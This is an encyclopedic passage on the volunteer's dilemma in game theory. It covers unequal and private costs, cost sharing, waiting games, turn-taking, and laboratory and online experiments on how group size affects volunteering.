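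The formal test for risk dominance multiplies what each player would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. If the strong household is calling, it would lose 6 by stopping and the weak one would lose 5 by making a needless call, so the product is 30. If the weak household is calling, it would lose 5 by stopping and the strong one would lose 4 by making a needless call, so the product is 20. In a two-player volunteer's dilemma, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the one in which the player with the lower cost ratio acts.

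For larger groups with one strong player and equally weak others, Diekmann printed a sketch of a proof by Selten that the full theory still picks the strong player as the volunteer. A tiny difference in cost can therefore change the prediction sharply. When fifty households have equal costs, the theory picks the symmetric equilibrium, in which the street often stays dark. If one household's cost is a penny lower, that household is certain to call, so the lights always come back, however many neighbours there are.

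Selten's sketch also covers a group in which all players are equal except one, who is weaker. The theory selects the weak player as the volunteer, because selecting any of the strong players would mean treating equals unequally.

Evolutionary models give a less definite answer. *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* (He, Wang and Li, 2014) models one strong player and several weak ones who all follow the same strategy. The fully mixed equilibrium is unstable, so a population would drift away from it. Play can settle with the strong player always volunteering or, if the strong player's cost ratio is not too low, with the strong player always free-riding while the weak ones mix among themselves. The outcome depends on where the population started. In the three-household example, the second outcome has the two weak households each calling half the time, so the street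 stays dark a quarter of the time. The model may help explain why queens police the eggs in some species of social insect and workers do it in others.

### Diekmann's experiment

To see which prediction was closer, Diekmann recruited 328 students in the cafeteria of the University of Mannheim and gave each of them one version of the game. The benefit was 100 points, worth ten German marks (about six US dollars). Group size was two or five, and the cost of volunteering ranged from 10 to 80 points. The students were told that their points would be converted into money, but they had no real partners, and the version they had drawn determined their payment. Diekmann analysed the answers of the 301 students who correctly worked out their own payoffs.

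| Own cost | Partner's cost | Holding back, mixed equilibrium | Holding back, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 39% |
| 50 | 40 | 40% | 55% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 93% |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 16% |

In all six versions with unequal costs, students volunteered less when their partner's cost was lower and more when their own was lower. The mixed equilibrium predicts the opposite. The wider the gap between the costs, the closer students came to the equilibrium in which only the player with the lower cost volunteers.

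The pattern did not hold in groups of five. Among four students with a cost of 50 and one with a cost of 40, the strong player held back 70% of the time and the weak ones only 44%, as the paradox predicts. Diekmann suspected a fluke, since weak players in such groups held back far less than the 80% that the mixed equilibrium predicts, and less than students in any of three earlier experiments with equal costs. He may be right, as each version had only about thirty students. It is harder to dismiss the finding that students with a cost of 40 and weaker partners held back 33% of the time in pairs but 70% in fives, because under Harsanyi and Selten's theory the strong player should act whatever the size of the group.

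Diekmann's data also show that risk dominance alone can't explain how often strong players volunteer. Kawagoe and colleagues showed that the equilibrium with the strong player volunteering is risk dominant in every unequal version Diekmann ran, yet strong players volunteered 95% of the time in one version and 30% in another. Kawagoe's team compared several models on his results and on a new experiment of their own, which included a three-player game. Quantal response equilibrium, the model of noisy choices, fitted both sets of data best, though no model explained all the results.

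### Unequal costs over many rounds

Diekmann's students chose once and learned nothing about the result. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, had 144 undergraduates in Los Angeles play 24 rounds for real money, in groups of two or six that changed every round. Everyone in a group got $1 if at least one member volunteered. Volunteering cost 20 or 60 cents, depending on a random draw. In half the sessions, players could see the costs of everyone in their group before they chose.

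In pairs with one low-cost and one high-cost player, the low-cost player volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost player 16%. The mixed equilibrium predicts 40% and 80%. In groups of six with three players of each kind, low-cost players volunteered 53% of the time and high-cost players 7%. The costs in these groups are too far apart for all six players to mix in equilibrium. Healy and Pate favor an equilibrium in which the low-cost players mix, volunteering 55% of the time, and the high-cost players never volunteer, which is close to what the students did.

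Pairs with equal costs did worse than pairs with unequal costs. When both people could volunteer for 20 cents, each did so only 51% of the time, while the symmetric equilibrium predicts 80%. If the two choices were independent, the pair would get nothing 24% of the time, compared with about 7% for a pair with costs of 20 and 60 cents. Even after the cost of volunteering, the unequal pair would earn about $1.59 a round between them and the equal pair about $1.32. Raising one person's cost from 20 to 60 cents therefore made the pair better off, because both could then see who should volunteer.

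### Punishing a thief

The same effect appears when the volunteer's task is to punish a wrongdoer. Diekmann and Przepiorka also ran a version of their stealing game in which recovering the money still cost one victim 25 units but cost the other two 35. At least one victim paid after 81% of thefts, up from 73% when the cost was 25 for all three, and exactly one paid after 66%, up from 50%. The victims recovered their money more often and with less waste, even though two of them faced a higher cost.

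Somebody was more likely to pay when one victim had a lower cost than the others, even when nobody had a selfish reason to pay. In the missing hero dilemma, where a victim pays more than the 50 units they get back, somebody paid after 44% of thefts when all three costs were 55, and after 60% when the costs were 55, 65 and 65. The victims seem to have used the difference in costs to work out which of them should act.

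Potential thieves stole less often when the victims' costs differed. In the later rounds, a thief whose victims recovered the money also lost 60 units. In those rounds, potential thieves stole 21% of the time when one victim had a cost of 25 and the others 35, compared with 39% when all had a cost of 25. In the game with costs above 50, the rates were 41% with unequal costs and 63% with equal costs.

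Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, then varied the number of victims, using the same costs and 252 students in Zurich. When all victims had equal costs, they punished 47% of the time in groups of two and 24% in groups of five, compared with equilibrium rates of 50% and 16%. Because students in groups of five punished more often than predicted, the chance that somebody would punish did not fall with group size, though it should have dropped from 75% to 58% in equilibrium.

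In Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment, when one victim had a lower cost than the others, that victim punished 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, while the others almost never did. This gap goes against the prediction that group size doesn't affect how often the low-cost player punishes. It shrank with practice, to 90% versus 84% in the last five of the fifteen rounds. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that students in the larger groups took longer to notice that one of them had a lower cost. They divided the rounds into stages after seeing the results, so they treat this explanation as a conjecture for further experiments to test.

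They also leave open whether the lower cost works by giving the strong player a better reason to act or only by making that player stand out. An experiment could test this by giving one victim a higher cost than the rest. If standing out is enough, people might expect the victim with the higher cost to act even though others could do so at a lower cost, as Selten's sketch implies.

### When nobody knows anyone else's cost

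Strangers can rarely see how much each of them minds making a phone call. If costs are private, each player can only follow a rule of the form "volunteer if my cost is below some cutoff", like the two households whose calls cost between 2.9 and 3.1. The paradox disappears, because low-cost players now volunteer and high-cost players hold back. With a benefit U for everyone, the cutoff t is the cost at which a player is indifferent:

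the probability that all the others have costs above t = t/U

In Healy and Pate's remaining sessions, players knew their own cost but not the others'. In a pair, the partner was equally likely to have a cost of 20 cents or 60 cents, so if only low-cost players volunteer, the chance that the partner won't act is 0.5. That is more than 0.2 and less than 0.6, so a low-cost player should always volunteer and a high-cost player never should. In pairs, low-cost students volunteered 78% of the time and high-cost students 36%. In groups of six, the rates were 60% and 11%.

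Hiding players' costs from one another raised the overall rate of volunteering from 37.5% to 46.5%. Failures still became slightly more common, rising from 18.5% to 21% in pairs and from 14% to 19% in groups of six, because the volunteering was less well coordinated. Two low-cost partners would both volunteer, while the low-cost player in an unequal pair volunteered less reliably than when costs were visible. Players who could see everyone's costs earned about $2.40 more over the session.

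The effect of group size also changes when costs are private. Suppose the lights are worth 10 to each household and a call costs each one between 2 and 4, with every value equally likely. The table compares this street with one where costs range from 0 to 10. In both cases, households follow the equilibrium cutoff.

| Households | Costs 2 to 4: nobody calls | Costs 2 to 4: average payoff | Costs 0 to 10: nobody calls | Costs 0 to 10: average payoff |
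|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7.00 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 11% | 7.11 | 25% | 6.25 |
| 5 | 18% | 7.51 | 20% | 7.62 |
| 10 | 20% | 7.72 | 14% | 8.40 |
| 50 | 20% | 7.94 | 5% | 9.45 |

As the first street grows, its lights stay off more often, but the average household is better off. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) proved in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* that this holds generally. Even if the chance of success falls with every added player, no one's expected welfare falls, whatever their cost, and it rises for people whose costs are high enough.

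The cutoff t explains why. A household with a cost below t calls and gets U − K. A household with a cost above t holds back and loses U only if all the others do too, which happens with probability t/U, so its average payoff is U − t. So every household's average payoff is U minus its own cost or the cutoff, whichever is smaller. Adding neighbours lowers the cutoff, because a larger group is more likely to include a household with a low cost, and the others can leave the call to that household. On the first street the cutoff is 3.33 with two households and 2.06 with fifty. A household with a cost of 4 gets 6 if it lives alone, and on average 6.67 with one neighbour and 7.94 with forty-nine. A household with the lowest possible cost always calls, so it gets 8 in every case.

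When costs are equal and known, the cutoff cannot fall, so the extra failures exactly offset the savings on calls. When costs vary and are private, the savings exceed the losses because the most costly calls disappear first.

The chance of failure on a very long street approaches the lowest possible cost divided by U, which is 20% on the first street and zero on the second. If even a small share of people can do the task at almost no cost, a large enough group will nearly always succeed, so the prediction that larger groups fail more often depends on there being no such people. In Healy and Pate's experiment, groups of six failed less often than pairs, contrary to the calculated equilibria, and their members each earned about $3.40 more over the session.

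Even so, larger groups fall further short of what they could achieve. Battaglini and Palfrey proved that the total loss grows without limit as the group grows, even if the lowest possible cost is zero. On the second street, if the household with the lowest cost always made the only call, two households would together be 4.2 better off than in equilibrium, ten would be 15 better off and fifty would be 27 better off. The loss per household falls, however, because more households share it.

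Whether larger groups do worse therefore depends on whose interests count. Each player can expect to do at least as well in a larger group, but an outsider who needs the help may not. The drowning swimmer in Diekmann's example cares only about the chance that someone on the shore will act. If the rescue would be costly even for the most willing person there, then in equilibrium someone is less likely to act when there is a crowd on the shore than when there are two people.

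## Sharing the cost, talking, waiting and taking turns

On the street described so far, every caller bears the full cost, the households can't talk, they all choose at once, and the power fails only once. In real groups, at least one of these restrictions usually doesn't apply. Lifting some of them removes most of the temptation to hold back, while lifting others hardly reduces it.

### Splitting the cost

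Suppose a blocked drain is flooding the street. One resident can clear it in three hours, three residents can clear it in one, and a dry street is worth 10 to each household. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, give similar examples, such as repainting a community centre, or complaining about a smoker in a restaurant, which is less embarrassing when others complain too. They changed one rule of the game, so that if m players volunteer, each bears a cost of K/m instead of K.

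When volunteers share the cost, extra volunteers waste nothing, because the work costs the street K in total whether one household does it or ten. The street loses out only if nobody volunteers. The best rule for the group is therefore for everybody to turn out, which gives each of ten households 9.7 when K is 3. This isn't an equilibrium, because any household could stay indoors, save 0.3 and still have a dry street.

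The symmetric equilibrium depends on what a volunteer can expect to pay. The group pays K whenever at least one player volunteers, which has probability 1 − q^n, so each player's average payment is K(1 − q^n)/n. Players pay only when they volunteer, which they do with probability p, so the average payment of someone who volunteers is K(1 − q^n)/(np). Players are willing to mix when this equals what a volunteer gains by removing the risk that nobody else acts:

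U × q^(n−1) = K(1 − q^n)/(np)

In the original game, the right-hand side is K. For two players, the new condition reduces to q = K/(2U − K). With U = 10 and K = 3, q is 3/17, so each household volunteers 82% of the time instead of 70%, and the chance that neither volunteers falls from 9% to 3%.

Weesie and Franzen proved that there is only one such equilibrium for any group size, that players volunteer more often in it than they would if each paid the full cost, and that the chance of failure still rises as the group grows. In a very large group with these payoffs, the chance of failure approaches 13%, compared with 30% when every volunteer pays in full.

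When the cost is shared, a household does better with more neighbours. In the original game it expects 7 however many neighbours it has. With shared costs it expects 8.2 with one neighbour and 8.7 with nine, even though the drain is more likely to stay blocked with nine. The equilibrium also now gives a household more than the 7 it can guarantee itself by volunteering, which answers Harsanyi's objection that players have no reason to prefer the equilibrium.

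Volunteers can also share a cost by drawing lots, so that one of them does all the work. On average this costs each of them the same as an equal split, but people who dislike risk will volunteer less often if they might have to do everything. Weesie and Franzen suggest, but did not test, that people might volunteer more often with a lottery when the group is trying to avert a loss, since people often take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains.

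A study tested whether sharing the cost brings out more volunteers by posting questionnaires to 850 students at the University of Berne and analysing 465 replies. The benefit was 100 points, a volunteer's cost was 40 or 80, and each student answered for one version of the game.

| Group size | Cost | Full cost: predicted | Full cost: observed | Shared cost: predicted | Shared cost: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
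| 2 | 40 | 60% | 46% | 75% | 66% |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 21% | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 40 | 26% | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| 4 | 80 | 7% | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| 8 | 40 | 12% | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| 8 | 80 | 3% | 15% | 6% | 29% |

In five of the six comparisons, students volunteered more often when the cost was shared, and the sixth was nearly a tie. The theory's exact predictions failed. Weesie and Franzen had thought that the theory might predict behavior better with shared costs, because that equilibrium is worth playing, but the largest errors in the table are in shared-cost games. Each version had only about forty students, so the results in individual cells are unreliable, though the overall effect of sharing is clear.

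### When extra hands cut the total cost

A second volunteer sometimes cuts the cost to each by more than half. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) give the example of countries that send warships against pirates. Each can patrol the waters nearest its own coast, and a larger fleet may deter some attacks. Their other main example is whistleblowing, where an employer could easily punish one employee for speaking out but would struggle to punish twenty.

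In their model the benefit is 1 and each of m volunteers pays K^m. On the scale used here, with U = 10 and K = 3, a lone volunteer pays 3, two pay 0.9 each and three pay 0.27 each. The total bill falls from 3 to 1.8 to 0.81. This table gives the chance that nobody volunteers under each cost rule, in the symmetric equilibrium:

| Players | Everyone pays in full | Volunteers split K | Cost synergies |
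|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 22% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 29% | 12.3% | 1.9% |

With synergies, the risk of failure rises slightly at first as the group grows and then falls. At a lower cost, with K at 1, it falls from the start, from about 1 in 8,000 with two players to about 1 in 850,000 with ten. When K is 5, the risk rises with group size, as in the original game, from 11% with two players to 23% with ten. Amir and colleagues proved that these are the only three patterns, with low costs favouring large groups and high costs favouring small ones. Each player still volunteers less often as the group grows, but when costs are low the extra players more than make up for it.

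The mixed equilibrium can give a higher average payoff than designating one volunteer. Two households with K = 3 average 8.9 each when both mix, compared with 8.5 when one of them always does the job alone. In the original game, the corresponding figures are 7 and 8.5. The group's total cost is always lowest when either one person or everyone volunteers.

These results depend heavily on the formula, in which K sets both the size of the cost and how fast it falls as more people volunteer. If K is 9, a second volunteer lowers each person's cost only to 8.1, whereas an equal split would lower it to 4.5. So the finding that high-cost jobs go undone more often in larger groups partly reflects an assumption that extra volunteers barely reduce each person's cost on such jobs. Amir and colleagues chose the formula because they could solve it, and they did not measure how costs fall among navies or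 whistleblowers. It is safer to conclude that a larger group can be an advantage if volunteering together lowers each person's cost enough.

### Settling it by talking

Talking looks like an easy solution, because a promise to volunteer is believable in this game. If a household says it will call and its neighbours rely on that, it gets 7 if it calls and 0 if it doesn't.

Somebody has to make the promise first, however. Suppose that if nobody does, the households fall back on the symmetric equilibrium, in which each expects 7. A household that promises to call also gets 7. A household that says nothing expects 7 if everyone else says nothing and gets 10 if somebody else promises. Saying nothing is never worse than promising and sometimes better, so selfish households will wait for someone else to promise, just as they waited for someone else to call.

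They do better by discussing a procedure, such as the drawing of lots described earlier. Everyone has a reason to agree to that, and the household chosen has a reason to call, because the others won't. Weesie and Franzen argue similarly that when costs are shared, everyone would prefer a lottery among the whole group to one among only those who volunteer.

An organiser can run the lottery, but may be unable to pay or punish anyone and may not know what the task would cost each member. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies these difficulties in groups that need some minimum number of volunteers. In its example, a community of ten needs three people to give up an afternoon for an event worth 0.5 to each member, and the cost of the afternoon varies between 0 and 1. If the organiser picks three at random, everyone gains on average by joining the scheme, since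 even a member with a cost of 1 expects to lose only 0.3 for a gain of 0.5. But a member whose cost is above 0.5 will not turn up when picked. Battaglini and Palfrey therefore require a scheme to be *obedient*, meaning that whoever it picks wants to go.

They also require it to be *honest*, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their cost. An organiser who gave the job to whoever claimed the lowest cost would fail this test, because people could avoid the work by claiming a high cost, without any penalty.

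In Battaglini and Palfrey's solution, the organiser asks who is willing. If too few say yes, the organiser calls the event off, so nobody wastes an afternoon. If enough say yes, the organiser picks exactly the number required at random from those willing. Each person picked knows that the others will come and that the event would fail if they stayed away, so they go. Battaglini and Palfrey proved that in large groups this does almost as well as any scheme in which people answer honestly and do as they are asked.

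In a strict volunteer's dilemma, K is below U for everyone, so a draw among all the players always picks someone who will do the job. Asking who is willing matters when K is above U for some members, like the mountain residents who would rather sit in the dark than hike. For a job that needs one person, asking turns the game into Weesie and Franzen's lottery, where a volunteer may have to bear K, but this becomes less likely as more people volunteer. Some people for whom K is below U will therefore still say no.

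According to Battaglini and Palfrey, how much such an organiser can achieve depends on how fast the number of volunteers needed grows with the group size, n. If it grows more slowly than n^(2/3), which is 100 for a group of a thousand and 10,000 for a group of a million, the chance of success approaches certainty in very large groups even without an organiser. If it grows faster, the chance approaches zero even with one. A job that always needs one person is well within the first case, which agrees with the earlier result for a street where calling could cost anything from 0 to 10.

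The organiser matters most for groups of ordinary size. When the number of contributors needed grows faster than n^(2/3), an unorganised group beyond a certain size has no chance of success, while an organised group's chance shrinks slowly and never reaches zero. Battaglini and Palfrey think voluntary schemes can work for groups of thousands, but a nation of tens of millions needs a government that can compel contributions. They also cite experiments in which players who could talk before contributing, but could not force one another to contribute, came up with similar schemes by themselves.

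### Waiting for someone else

In a real power cut, a household can keep deciding whether to call, and might sit in the dark for twenty minutes before it does. Any household can end the wait at any moment by calling, at cost K, but everyone suffers until one does. Game theorists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*.

Suppose an hour of darkness costs each household 1, and calling costs 3. Waiting one more minute costs a household 1/60, but saves it 3 if a neighbour calls during that minute. The household is indifferent between calling and waiting when the chance of that is 1 in 180, or one call from the neighbours every three hours on average. With two households, the only neighbour must call at that rate. With ten, the nine neighbours together must call at that rate, so each calls at one-ninth of it.

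| Households | Average wait | Average loss from darkness | Average loss from calling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 2.70 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 50 | 2 hours 56 minutes | 2.94 | 0.06 | 3 |

Being able to wait does not help the households. Each loses 3 on average, exactly what it would have lost by calling at once, and larger groups wait longer. The households always get the benefit eventually, which is not guaranteed when everyone chooses simultaneously, but they lose just as much through delay.

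Shapira and Eshel, in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, found the same result when the stakes are life and death. They use Richard Dawkins's example of emperor penguins at the edge of the ice, where each hangs back because a seal may be in the water, but all will starve if none dives. If the first to dive has a one in ten chance of being eaten, each penguin's overall chance of survival in equilibrium is nine in ten, whether there are two penguins or two hundred. This holds even if penguins die one by one while they wait, because the survivors become more willing to dive.

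Differences between the players can end the wait at once. Jeroen Weesie showed in 1993 that if everyone knows who is best placed to volunteer, that player does so immediately. In *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (1994), Bilodeau and Slivinski explain why this happens when the wait has a time limit. Suppose the electricity company will discover the fault by itself after ten hours, and that calling costs Ann 2 and Bob 3.

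1. A call saves an hour of darkness for each hour left, so Bob will never call after hour seven, and Ann will never call after hour eight.
2. If the street is still dark just after hour seven, Ann knows that Bob won't call, so she will.
3. Bob would rather wait up to three hours for Ann than pay 3, so he won't call between hours four and seven either.
4. Ann can work this out, so she will call at hour four instead of waiting until seven.
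5. The same reasoning carries back to the start, and Ann calls immediately.

Other things being equal, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost volunteers. Players are also more likely to volunteer if they are more impatient or have longer to enjoy the benefit. Bilodeau and Slivinski infer that professors close to retirement are less likely to agree to chair a department than younger colleagues, who have longer to live with the results. If the wait could last forever, step 1 would fail, and there would again be an equilibrium for each possible volunteer.

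The argument also holds only if everyone knows everyone's costs and reasons many steps ahead. When costs are private, waiting has an advantage over simultaneous choice. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1984 that players with higher costs wait longer, so the group loses some time but the player with the lowest cost volunteers.

Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, compared four situations that differ in whether players can see one another act and whether they know one another's costs and benefits. If players can't see one another act, waiting is pointless, so each will volunteer either at once or not at all. As with the private costs described earlier, uncertainty can make a player more likely to volunteer, and enough of it can make larger groups more likely to succeed.

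*Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* describes a waiting game with a deadline. If nobody has volunteered by then, one player is chosen at random to do the job. Players who don't know how costly the job would be for them may prefer not to find out, even for free, because knowing would affect how the waiting game goes. If the deadline is short enough, perhaps only one of them will find out. Shi (2025) examined procrastinators, who give extra weight to immediate costs. When two friends each hope the other will plan their trip, and the work comes before the pleasure, the delay is longer if either friend is more prone to procrastinate.

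People in the laboratory do not wait as these models predict. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, ran a game in which everyone's payoff shrank the longer the group went without a volunteer. In theory, one player could volunteer at once while the others did nothing, but groups mostly failed to coordinate on this. Players volunteered more readily when the cost of doing so was low, and on average they acted earlier than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. Some were much more inclined to free-ride than others.

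Lin (2013), in *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas*, used the same payoffs with pairs of students in Taiwan. Each chose in advance when to stop a clock that ran down from 30. In one version, stopping it immediately gave the volunteer 3 and the partner about 21, and if neither stopped it, both got 1. Students played this version against other students, then against a computer that replayed students' earlier choices, and then against students again. They stopped the clock immediately 19% of the time against the computer, compared with 4% and 6% against other students. They chose never to stop it 38% of the time against the computer, compared with 48% and 54% against students.

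Lin attributes the gap to envy. The students were less willing to make a sacrifice when another student would gain seven times as much from it. This is the dislike of being a sucker that Cullity describes, and here it raises K. Some students may also have held out in the hope of teaching the others to give in, which cannot work against replayed choices because they are fixed.

### Taking turns

If the power fails every month, two households can call in alternate months. With K = 3, each then gets an average payoff of 8.5 a month, compared with 7 in the equilibrium of the one-off game, and the two never both call.

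Players can take turns without threatening to punish anyone who skips a turn. In the repeated volunteer's dilemma, having one caller is an equilibrium in each month, so nobody gains by departing from the schedule, however little they care about the future. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains today by cheating, so cooperation survives only if the players care enough about later punishment.

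But repetition also creates many other equilibria, including one in which the same household calls every time, so it takes experiments to learn whether people find the fair schedule. Kloosterman and Mago (2023), in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, studied pairs under three conditions. When both players had the same cost, most pairs took turns. When one player always had the higher cost, behavior varied widely from pair to pair. When the higher cost fell on one player or the other at random, the low-cost player was more likely to volunteer, but pairs did not coordinate as well as Kloosterman and Mago had predicted.

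An example shows why a permanent difference in cost is awkward. Let U be 10, and let calling cost Ann 2 and Bob 6.

| Rule | Ann's average | Bob's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always calls | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| They alternate | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Ann does all the work under the rule with the lower total cost, while the fairer rule wastes 2 a month. Pairs may choose different rules because they weigh fairness and efficiency differently. If the low cost instead moves between Ann and Bob at random, whoever has it that month can make the call. Each then averages 9, so this rule is both fair and efficient. That makes the imperfect coordination in this condition harder to explain.

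Riyanto and Roy, in *Path of intertemporal cooperation and limits to turn-taking behavior*, found a similar limit in groups of three who could not communicate. Players took turns perfectly only when their costs were equal, and seldom took turns when doing so was inefficient.

Households that face the drain repeatedly could also clear it together each time. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines when such an arrangement can last. It is harder to sustain than turn-taking, because a household that stays home while the others work saves its share of the cost and still gets the benefit. Suppose m households share the work, and the others punish any shirker by leaving it to clear the drain alone from then on. Shirking saves K/m once, but adds K − K/m to the shirker's cost each time after that. If a household values each future payoff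 at a fraction d of the one before it, it gains nothing by shirking as long as d is at least 1/m.

Two households must therefore each value next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's, while ten households sharing the work need only value it a tenth as much. Amir and colleagues found this pattern in their model, where sharing is hardest to sustain between two volunteers and gets easier with more volunteers and with more players. A single volunteer does not need to value future payoffs.

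They conclude that it is best for everyone to volunteer every time, because this is efficient, equal and relatively easy to sustain. For the drain, turn-taking gives each household the same average payoff and can be sustained however impatient the households are. Sharing is better when the group may break up before everyone has had a turn, because nobody is left having paid for the rest.

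## What people do in experiments

The symmetric equilibrium predicts that as a group grows, each member volunteers less often and the group is more likely to have no volunteer at all. The second prediction holds only if volunteering becomes very rare in large groups, because even if only a fifth of people volunteer, a group of 21 will have no volunteer less than 1% of the time. Experimenters have seldom found volunteering to be that rare.

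### Early tests

In Diekmann's 1986 experiments, people volunteered less in larger groups, though Bergstrom and colleagues point out that the payments were hypothetical. Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, tested a far wider range of group sizes. Each of 203 people chose once, in a game with between 1 and 100 other players, where the benefit U was 100 and the cost of volunteering K was 50. Bergstrom and colleagues list these payments as hypothetical too, but according to Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, Franzen sorted the subjects into groups afterwards and paid them.

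| Group size | Volunteering: equilibrium | Volunteering: observed | Nobody volunteers: equilibrium | Nobody volunteers: from observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 42% | 6% |
| 7 | 11% | 25% | 45% | 13% |
| 9 | 8% | 35% | 46% | 2% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| 51 | 1.4% | 20% | 49% | 0% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 35% | 50% | 0% |

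Volunteering fell with group size, though not smoothly. The bumps may be chance, since about 25 people answered for each size and one person's answer moves a rate by about four percentage points. The gap between predicted and actual volunteering in large groups is too wide to be chance. In the group of 101, people volunteered about fifty times as often as they would in equilibrium.

The last column, which Goeree and Holt published alongside Franzen's rates, matches the chance that nobody volunteers if people choose independently at the observed rate. For pairs, that chance is 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%. Because the column isn't a count of groups that failed, Franzen's data are only an indirect test of the second prediction.

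Franzen also ran one-shot versions of other games. Group size made no difference to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken, so larger groups don't reduce cooperation in every game. But cooperation fell as groups grew in the assurance game, a stag hunt with more players, where people can't free-ride on one volunteer. The drop in the volunteer's dilemma could therefore be partly due to something other than the hope that someone else will act.

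Goeree and colleagues tested both predictions with real money. Their groups had 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 members, and subjects played for 20 rounds. Subjects volunteered less often as groups grew, as predicted, but groups with no volunteer also became rarer, contrary to the second prediction. Repetition matters because the equilibrium may describe what people learn to do, not how they start. After 20 rounds, larger groups were still more likely than smaller ones to have a volunteer.

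### One decision, in groups of up to 103

Kopányi-Peuker had 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia make a single decision at the end of an unrelated experiment. The benefit was €10 and the cost €5 or €8. Everyone knew the exact size of their group, and subjects in the two laboratories played together over the internet.

| Group size | Cost | Number of groups | Volunteering: equilibrium | Volunteering: observed | Nobody volunteers: equilibrium | Nobody volunteers: observed |
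|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 33 | 29% | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| 15 | €5 | 6 | 5% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| 39 | €5 | 1 | 2% | 23% | 49% | 0% |
| 103 | €5 | 1 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | €8 | 32 | 11% | 20% | 72% | 59% |
| 15 | €8 | 6 | 2% | 11% | 79% | 0% |
| 39 | €8 | 1 | 0.6% | 23% | 80% | 0% |
| 92 | €8 | 1 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% | 0% |

Kopányi-Peuker calls the effect of group size non-monotonic, meaning that volunteering doesn't consistently rise or fall as groups grow. But the evidence for a rise is weak. Of the comparisons between group sizes at the same cost, only two were significant even at the 10% level: the fall from groups of 3 to groups of 15 at the lower cost, and the rise from 15 to 39 at the higher cost. A simpler reading is that volunteering falls a little once a group has more than a few people and then stays near a fifth.

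Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, but some were lucky. At a volunteering rate of 11%, a group of 15 would have no volunteer about one time in six, and the chance that all six such groups would have one was about a third. The two largest groups were practically certain to have a volunteer, but they spent far more than necessary. In the group of 103, 22 people paid €5 each when one would have been enough. The group still earned an average of €8.93 per person, compared with an expected €5 in equilibrium.

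Subjects in Valencia volunteered more often than those in Amsterdam. The most likely reason is that subjects with a background in economics volunteered less, and they made up about 67% of the Amsterdam subjects but 18% of those in Valencia. Women volunteered more than men overall, though the difference was clear only in groups of three at the lower cost.

Kopányi-Peuker also asked people for their reasons. Those who held back mostly said they had expected others to volunteer, and few minded the thought of ending up worse off than their neighbours. Volunteers agreed strongly that they wanted to make everyone better off, but even more strongly that they wanted to be sure of earning something. This second motive is closer to the caution of Guha's pessimists than to altruism. The answers are weak evidence because people were explaining choices they had already made.

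### Real work online

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020), in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, studied volunteering in real work rather than in a laboratory. They hired almost 2,800 people through a German website for small paid jobs, without telling them that they were in an experiment. Each worker rated 30 online comments for hate speech and earned €0.90. The employer then asked for a volunteer from the worker's team to rate 30 more. If at least one person agreed, everyone on the team would get another €0.90. Nobody learned what the others had chosen.

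Among workers who knew their exact team size, 54.5% volunteered in teams of 3, and 53.9% did in teams of both 30 and 300. Among workers who knew only a range, such as 200 to 400 people, between 52% and 54% volunteered. So neither prediction held. Volunteering barely fell as teams grew, and a team of 300 would have had about 160 volunteers for a job that needed one.

The workers responded to incentives. When the bonus depended only on a worker's own choice, 68% did the second round, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. These figures allow a rough prediction of how many should volunteer in a team. About 27% of workers apparently had a K of zero or less, since they would do the job unpaid. Another 32% had a K above U, since they wouldn't do it for €0.90 even when nobody else could earn it for them. Only the remaining 41% were in a strict volunteer's dilemma. In a team of 30, the workers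 willing to work unpaid make failure almost impossible, so everyone else should hold back and about 27% should volunteer. In a team of 3, about 41% should volunteer if the costs of those in the dilemma are spread evenly between 0 and U.

The observed volunteering rate was 54% in both, so in a large team about a quarter of all workers gave up several minutes' work for a bonus they would almost certainly have received anyway. Some may not have realised this. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a second run with more than 2,000 workers, in which the average worker in a team of 30 or 300 put the chance that somebody else would volunteer at about 70%, when it was practically 100%. On the same assumptions, even that belief would justify a volunteering rate of only about 40%, but the actual rates were again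 between 51% and 55%.

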